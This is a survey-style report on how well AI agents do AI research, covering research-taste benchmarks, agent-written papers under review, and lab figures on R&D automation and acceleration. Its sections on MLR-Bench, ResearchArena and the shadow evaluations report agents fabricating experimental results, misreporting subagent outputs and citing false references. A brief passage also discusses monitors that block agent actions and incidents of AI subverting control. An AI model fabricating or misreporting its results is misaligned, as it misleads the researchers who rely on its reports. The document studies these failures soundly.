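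Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement against the pair that hadn't taken part in the same discussion, so it can't be due only to discussion partners persuading each other.

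They then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. For this estimate, they took each proposal's score from a random researcher in the other discussion pair, so different people may have scored the two proposals. In 50 of the 92 pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement in those pairs was 83%.

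The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so even Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The models had one advantage over the people they were compared with, because they saw both proposals side by side.

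Some evidence suggests that the gap isn't fundamental. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

Agreement would be a good guide to quality if researchers' mistakes were independent. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

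q² + (1 − q)².

For 77% agreement, q is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels. Fable 5, which matched 60% of them, would have picked the better proposal about 64% of the time.

Researchers' mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because they read the same papers and often learn from the same people. If most of them overrate proposals that use a fashionable method, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a model that judges those proposals correctly will lose points. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so we can't tell how often this happened. Baig and colleagues also kept the pairs on which researchers felt confident, so the benchmark leaves out the close calls, where a better judge would be most useful.

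### Matching what a field did next

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), agents get a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and write proposals for new research. The benchmark compares these with the papers that the area's whole research community published in 2026, and also measures how much the proposals differ from each other. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities.

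Even when agents wrote up to 17 times as many proposals, the results levelled off well below the human level. Giving agents more information about the field affected how varied their proposals were much more than how closely they followed human research.

Some of the gap, however, could come from the filtering that human papers go through. A published paper has usually survived pilot experiments, criticism from colleagues and peer review, while an agent's proposal is closer to a first draft. If researchers had written down their first ideas at the end of 2025, many of those would also have had no counterpart among the papers of 2026.

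Models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did, even though the later ones may have seen some of the papers in training. Leaked papers are therefore unlikely to explain the scores. The result also raises doubts about what a match means, because newer models are better at nearly everything else in machine learning. Either their research taste got worse, or matching a field's output depends on something other than the quality of the ideas. For instance, later models may propose ideas that are less typical of human researchers.

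Research communities also miss some good ideas and pursue many bad ones. What people publish depends on funding, available equipment and what other groups are doing. An agent that proposed an excellent experiment in January 2026 would get no credit if nobody ran it that year, and one that predicted a crowded, unproductive line of work would score well. *IdeaTaste* is better evidence about whether agents think like a research community than about whether their ideas would work.

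Ideas can be checked against results when the experiments are small. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation score of each of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given its description and the earlier results from the same run. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, so an error of 0.01 counted as 0.5 if scores had been moving by 0.02 on average.

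Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation in training and scoring prevents the average error from falling below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two numbers, and on the current trend future models would close 90% of it by October 2030. That is much slower than a doubling every three months. The test compares a model's predictions with the experiment's actual results, not with other researchers' opinions, but it doesn't require the model to judge whether the experiment was worth running.

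## Complete research papers by agents, judged by reviewers

TASTE and *IdeaTaste* did not require proposals to be tested in experiments. An agent that writes a whole paper has to run the experiments, interpret the results and convince a reader. Usually no program can check whether it succeeded, so researchers have relied on grading by language models, anonymous conference reviewers, and experts who had already worked on the same question.

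### Language models as reviewers

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong et al., 2025) uses 201 topics from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences. Given a topic, such as building trust in language models, an agent comes up with an idea, expands it into a proposal, runs experiments and writes a paper. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grade each stage from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and the benchmark averages their scores. The rubrics are far more general than PaperBench's.

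Chen and colleagues evaluated ideas and proposals for all 201 topics but, to keep the work manageable, had agents run experiments and write complete papers for only ten. The six models they tested averaged between 7.7 and 8.1 for their ideas, and a small model with eight billion parameters scored barely below the best. The complete papers averaged between 3.8 and 4.7. The rubrics for ideas and papers differ, but a drop this large suggests that an idea's score is a poor predictor of the resulting paper's quality.

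The experiments were the main problem. In 8 of the 10 tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. When a program crashed, the coding agent (Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet) tended to make up plausible results and carry on, even when explicitly told not to. Human reviewers spotted some of the made-up results from the text alone. One noticed that random guessing scored 0.65 in a paper where it should have scored about 0.5. The LLM judges, which also had the code and logs, caught more cases.

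Ten experienced reviewers also graded the papers, with two reviewers per paper. The judges' scores differed from a human reviewer's score by about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because human reviewers often disagree. The two judges also disagreed with each other in their overall scores for two agent systems, each of which wrote ten papers.

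| Judge | AI Scientist-v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Each judge strongly preferred a different system, although the systems' average scores were about equal. One of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also run the experiments for MLR-Agent, so its scores may have been biased toward its own work.

### What changed when reviewers saw the files

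*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in a simple harness called ResearchArena. Three agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics, producing 117 papers at about $9 each. The researchers first submitted the papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript and scores it on the 0–10 scale of the ICLR conference.

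On that test, Claude Code looked about as good as people. Its papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.34 for 100 human papers that ICLR had rejected and 5.59 for 100 that it had accepted. However, the tool was bad at telling those two groups apart. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, with the standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.75 that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report, the chance that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one is

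Φ(0.25/√(0.59² + 0.75²)) ≈ 0.60,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would get 0.50. The human reviewers' scores for the same two groups were 1.52 points apart, although this comparison flatters them, because their scores had helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand. The table gives the average scores from both kinds of review, then the share of papers with each problem.

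| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan not carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The drop in scores can't all be due to the files, because the second round also used different reviewers and instructions. The inspection by hand is better evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues group the problems into three failure modes:

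- Fabricated results, which include invented numbers and comparisons the agent never ran. They also count settings that differ from the code and references with wrong details, so some cases may be carelessness.
- Underpowered experiments, which are too small to support a conclusion. An agent might use one small dataset, or a single random seed where it needs several.
- Mismatches between plan and execution, such as a comparison that the agent planned and never ran.

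The agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned about 13 experiments per paper but spent only 4.1 hours on the whole project, compared with 13 hours for Claude Code. Codex planned fewer than six, which left it with little evidence, though it was honest about this and often described its paper as a pilot study. Faster GPUs didn't raise Codex's score, which went from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated the eight topics that need a GPU.

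Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged the 117 papers themselves, knowing that agents had written them, and concluded that none would meet the standard of a top conference. All 351 reviews done with access to code and logs were also of agents' papers, so it isn't clear how much the same inspection would lower the scores of human papers. Some human papers probably have mistakes in their files too.

### Papers that passed blind review

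Reviewers who don't know that an agent wrote a paper can't mark it down for that reason. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts without template code. It first gets a simple version of its experiment working, then tunes it, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it searches a tree of programs, much like the harnesses for Kaggle competitions. Because there is no single metric to follow, a language model picks the most promising program, based on things like training behaviour and the quality of the plots.

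Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers generated by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One got an average score of 6.33, roughly in the top 45% of submissions and high enough for acceptance, but the researchers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a neural network combine familiar elements in new ways, and found no significant improvement. The reviewers liked its clear account of a negative result but wanted a better reason to expect the method to work. The researchers found further problems themselves, including a possible overlap between datasets and inaccurate figure captions.

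The system's ten papers in MLR-Bench were worse. Almost all of them contained fake results and described methods that the system hadn't implemented. The system wrote those papers using o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they don't show that the workshop paper had the same faults. But blind reviewers could easily miss such faults, because they mostly judge the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues point out that even NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line.

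Zochi, from the company Intology, met a higher standard when the main conference of ACL 2025 accepted its paper about getting language models to break their safety rules over a long conversation. It had more human help, though. Kirgis and colleagues say in one place that people helped only with preparing the manuscript, but elsewhere they also list internal review and the written reply to reviewers. A good reply can change a reviewer's mind, so it's hard to tell how much of the acceptance was due to Zochi's own work.

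### Why one acceptance is weak evidence

Even without human help, a single acceptance may be luck. Evidence for this comes from the two NeurIPS experiments with duplicate committees. The 2014 one covered 170 papers, as Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran it, explain in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 one covered 882, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

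In 2021, both committees accepted 99 of the papers and neither accepted 580. Exactly one committee accepted the other 203, or 23%. If the committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. A paper that one committee rejected had a chance of acceptance by the other of

203/(2 × 580 + 203) ≈ 14.9%.

A more selective conference wouldn't solve the problem. One committee chose 29 papers for the highest honours, talks and spotlight presentations, and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists.

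Suppose an agent writes mediocre papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance. This assumed rate is a bit lower than the 14.9% because many of the rejected NeurIPS papers were close calls. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance from k submissions is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, by the pass@k formula.

| Submissions | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
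| 7 | 52% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 29 | 95% |

With seven submissions, at least one lucky acceptance is more likely than not. At ResearchArena's $9 per paper, 29 papers would cost about $260. If all the papers shared a flaw that most reviewers dislike, the developer would need more of them, because their chances of acceptance wouldn't be independent, but the papers would still be cheap.

An acceptance is more informative when the developer reports every submission. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance if the mediocre agent wrote it and a 50% chance if a strong agent did. If the developer announces a single submission in advance, acceptance is five times as likely with the strong agent. If the developer instead submits ten papers without disclosing the number and announces any success, the strong agent will almost always get at least one accepted, but the mediocre agent will too 65% of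 the time, so the announcement is only about 1.5 times as likely with the strong agent.

Yamada and colleagues reported all three of their submissions. But a workshop that would take a paper from around the 45% mark can't be very selective. If each paper had only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in 49% of the time. The result shows that the system can write a paper good enough for a workshop, but not how often.

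### The shadow evaluations

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues avoid both the randomness of blind review and the leniency of LLM judges. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. These researchers wrote the research questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

The Personas question is whether a language model's personas can be broken down into separate traits, then measured and controlled through changes to the model's weights. The other question concerns TabPFN, a model that reads some labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows differ too much from the labelled ones, its predictions can get worse without anybody noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this without knowing the correct labels for the new rows, and that stays silent when changes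 in the data don't make the predictions worse.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for GPUs, and full access to the web and a virtual machine. It could have its drafts reviewed by a second agent that saw only the finished PDF, and by three outside tools, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

One author of each original paper graded the agent's paper on the NeurIPS form.

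| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the research engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and the TabPFN agent worked out why four rented GPU machines kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues intervened to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable drafts. The last two interventions probably improved the agents' grades.

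Both reviewers were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The Personas agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more widely, which its reviewer considered surprising.

The agents then narrowed their research. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It gave up its most ambitious claim after one early test, and a fairer comparison with a rival method later overturned its main result. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data, and then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals couldn't beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but he called generalizing from a few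 failures a "proof by example" fallacy.

### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The first was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. Both agents drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data, and treated the resulting negative findings as substantial.

The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running the better experiment they needed. They also gave the serious objections about the same weight as the many minor ones. The Stanford tool, by contrast, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

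The third failure was ineffective backtracking. The agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its whole approach and started again. The task required a paper and gave them no way to decline, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results, but they had plenty of time to try a different approach.

They also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their API credit. One announced that it had finished with seven hours left before its deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and don't account for an agent being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

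The agents stopped following instructions as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a paid review available, but only one used it.

Unlike the agents in MLR-Bench and ResearchArena, these agents didn't fabricate results in their final papers. Their subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Newer models may be more honest, but the instruction to double-check subagents' work probably also helped.

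To test whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did better at finding a dataset with real changes over time or between groups, but its experiments were still underpowered and its paper contained nothing new. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Kirgis and colleagues don't report a grade from Nguyen for this run, so the comparison rests on their own judgment.

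### Predictions made beforehand

Before seeing any results, twelve coauthors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would get at least a weak accept. The median was 30%. Two people said 10% or less, and one said 95%. If the estimates applied to each paper separately and the outcomes were independent, a 30% estimate implies a 49% chance of two rejections, and a 95% estimate implies a 1 in 400 chance.

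The coauthors did well at predicting why the agents would fail. Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgement as the likely cause, and ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. They were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, and seven expected them to report results selectively, but neither happened.

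### Objections and replies

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper with probability p, the chance of two independent rejections would be (1 − p)², which falls below 5% only when p is above about 78%. The rejections alone therefore rule out only very high success rates. Kirgis and colleagues accept that their evidence is preliminary. Their stronger argument is that all the runs, including two earlier pilots, failed in similar ways, which can be seen in the logs.

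The reviews weren't blind, and at least one reviewer may have preferred his own approach. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, noted privately that it "basically misses the point of our paper". He said he would leave that comment out of a real review, but a preference like that could still lower a grade. Both reviewers are also coauthors of the shadow study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But many of the faults they found aren't matters of taste. Small datasets and excess pages would count against any submission, and the agents' own reviewers made much the same complaints. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge, but withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper wasn't public yet.

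The agents might have done better with a better harness. Asked beforehand whether a stronger harness could fix a failure to make even moderate progress, three coauthors said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. The OpenClaw bug also forced the TabPFN session to restart 14 times and the Personas session five times, losing some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were about equally bad despite this difference, and that Codex had the same problems. After the pilots, they had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, with little success. OpenClaw can handle at least some long projects. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent with a similar set-up and the older Opus 4.6 that built an iOS app and published it in the App Store. A harness designed specifically for research might still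 do better, for instance by forcing an agent to start again after several bad reviews.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.5 was nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, so newer agents may well choose better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Fable 5 for the research itself because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to add Opus 5, more papers and, if they get access, Fable 5. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they call agents' weakness at open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck but leave open how quickly better training could remove it. No follow-up runs seem to have appeared yet.

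Other work covers more papers in less depth. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey, finds that systems that do whole projects haven't consistently met the standards of major conferences. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares 456 agent runs with the choices behind 152 papers that ICLR selected for talks. The agents often failed to reach the researchers' key decisions, even though the papers were already public and the agents might have been expected to recall some of them. But this comparison also counts an agent as failing if it makes a different and equally good choice, which is much less of a problem when an expert judges the choice on its merits.

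## Measurements of agents at work inside AI laboratories

The shadow evaluations covered two research questions, whereas staff at AI companies give agents real research tasks all day. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on how well the agents do these tasks. As Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from the companies. However, each company decides what counts as success and what to publish.

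### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need for them.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

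Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The other figures come from OpenAI's summary.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
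| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

These rates are low compared with the benchmark results. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents still succeeded less than half the time on tasks estimated to take people two to four hours. The two figures involve different companies' models and different ways of estimating human time, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much worse agents do on real work than on benchmarks. But real tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge about a company's systems, which very likely explains some of the gap.

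### Who decides that a task succeeded

OpenAI described its method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which covers January to July. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines records of agents' work, judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks if it could not find a real outcome or if the outcome was uncertain. The November report builds on this work, so its rates presumably come from a similar classifier.

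Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. The published rate would be 40/70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The classifier can also overcount successes. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

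The September and November figures also use different definitions of success. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in to help, which happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November rates are for agents working alone, so comparing the two sets directly would underestimate the improvement.

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in those choices, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers give it one monitoring task for every four coding tasks, its overall rate is

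0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%.

If they later give it equal numbers of each, the rate is 52%, even though the agent hasn't improved. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ enormously in difficulty for an agent.

The bias can also make improvement look smaller than it is. In September, OpenAI said that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If researchers hand over harder work as soon as agents can manage the easy work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The rates at least doubled for both lengths of task, so some real improvement seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

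### The work that people keep

OpenAI sorts its research into six phases, using a classification from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. From January to August, OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every phase, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would choose a research direction.

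OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the November report, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

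These interviews are better evidence about research judgement than the success rates are, but they depend on researchers remembering accurately and dividing credit fairly. A researcher who has spent weeks on an idea may forget which part first came from an agent, or may give too much credit to a suggestion they would soon have thought of themselves.

Anthropic has tried to test judgement more directly by comparing the next step a model chose in a research session with the one a person chose. gentic.news, a news aggregator, reports that the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures are only as reliable as the method for deciding which step was better, because researchers seldom try both. Choosing the next step is also a smaller decision than choosing the project.

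### Use and usefulness

Researchers have increased the work they give to agents faster than the agents' success rates have risen. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent computation per day in October at the company's list prices, up 62% from September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth per day. The average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

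These figures measure the resources used in research rather than its results. An agent that fails at a task and tries it three more times uses about four times as much computation as an agent that succeeds on the first try. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its staff have less reason than customers to stop using agents for work of little value.

In a survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or in a separate question 30% of its compute, to keep the agents for three months. The trades were hypothetical. Even an accurate answer would show how much the agents help a team organised around them, which could be more than they would help a team that had kept doing the work itself.

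### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic measures how much of its research and development (R&D) its Claude models do. Its R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the main ones:

- AL0: AI isn't involved.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
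- AL4: AI leads, and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works with no human involvement, from identifying a problem to deploying the solution.

Anthropic rated its work using internal records, including Slack messages. The share of work rated AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5.

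Anthropic's index differs from a success rate because it includes tasks that nobody delegated to agents. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks. Its researchers give 40 to agents, which complete 20 alone. The agents' success rate is 50%, but they do only 20% of the work. If the researchers become more cautious and delegate only the 20 safest tasks, the agents might complete 16. Their success rate would rise to 80%, while their share of the work would fall to 16%. The index therefore avoids some of the selection problem in OpenAI's figures.

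Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution, or might rate it mostly from messages in which staff describe the successes. If the method was the same in both months, a constant tendency to misrate work as AL4 can't explain much of the rise, because the February figure was under 1%. But such errors could have become more common as more work came close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4.

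That boundary can also make gradual progress look sudden. If Claude did slightly under half of many tasks in February, and slightly over half in August with a little less direction, a large share of the work could move from "collaborates" to "leads" without much change in the time people saved.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. Suppose the index measured human working time, Claude needed no supervision for its 26%, and everything else took as long as before. The same work would then take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because people supervise work at AL4, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

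### When a company decides that a threshold has been crossed

AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for research automation, and a company is supposed to check whether a stronger model crosses them before releasing it. These checks have often relied on fixed tasks. OpenAI used PaperBench as one of its tests of self-improvement, and Anthropic tests its models on tasks such as making training code run faster.

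Fixed tasks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *wunan's shortform* complained that Anthropic had described all of its AI R&D tests as close to saturation in one system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The card also cited a survey in which the median heavy user reported getting twice as much done. The commenter doubted the survey because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

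METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also argues that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up R&D substantially before automating all of it.

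Anthropic has since estimated that speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That lower bound is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one, let alone a lasting one. In the later card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its own estimate on 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated

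acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before).

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports a result of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

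Fast progress in one year may not continue. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9. The acceleration for that year is 1.9 times the normal pace, but the pace may then fall back to 10 points a year. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out, but outsiders can't test those models.

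Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged two further limits. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 25% higher than METR's baseline, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9/1.25, or about 1.5.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in R&D, with a lot of uncertainty. If the 80% is a share of the extra 0.9, AI would account for about 0.7, which would raise the pace from 1 to 1.7 by itself. METR also found that the progress came mainly from people working with AI, not from agents contributing on their own.

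In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. The polls also used working without AI as the baseline, while the 1.9 compares the company with its own recent past, when staff already used AI. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

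Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said the redacted details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

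Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment within weeks. A company chooses which models to count and which years to use as the baseline, and whether it has crossed such a threshold may depend on those choices.

### Indicators that would be harder to misread

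Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen metrics, on the grounds that each one has weaknesses that others can offset. Besides benchmarks and staff surveys, they suggest tracking:

- how researchers divide their time
- how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions
- how many researchers a company employs, and how it distributes its compute
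- capital's share of R&D spending
- what AI systems have permission to do
- how often human reviewers miss defects in AI-made work
- incidents in which AI systems subvert control

Some of these measurements are ambiguous on their own. If agents replace researchers, spending should move from salaries to computers, and capital's share of spending will rise. But that share will also rise if a company buys more chips for training. A fall in headcount at the same time would make replacement a more likely explanation.

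The companies already publish a few such figures. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July. It also said its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. A low block rate could mean that agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of it, so interpreting the figure also requires tests of the monitor.

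Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose randomised trials, in which researchers don't choose what to delegate. A company could take 200 tasks before anyone had decided who should do them, and allow agents on a random half. If work of similar quality took an average of six hours without agents and four with them, the speed-up on those tasks would be 1.5, and the researchers' choices couldn't explain it. Such a trial would take a lot of staff time, because staff would have to do 100 tasks without tools that many of them say are worth 40% of their team.

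For commercially sensitive figures, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Officials could then examine evidence like the material Anthropic removed from METR's report without showing competitors how to make faster progress.

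## From benchmark scores to forecasts of research ability

METR's investigation at Anthropic took months and relied on confidential data. Most forecasters have only public benchmark scores, which they use to predict when agents will be able to do research. A typical prediction, from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, is that if recent trends hold, agents may in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Some economic models predict that many years of AI progress could then happen within months.

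Getting from a rising score to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The benchmark's tasks represent the work that AI researchers do.
2. Agents that get better at verifiable tasks also get better at open-ended ones.
3. Scores keep rising at about the recent rate.
4. The parts of research that benchmarks leave out don't hold back the rest.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Many of these forecasts start from METR's time horizons, which measure an agent's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors follow METR's chart of these horizons closely.

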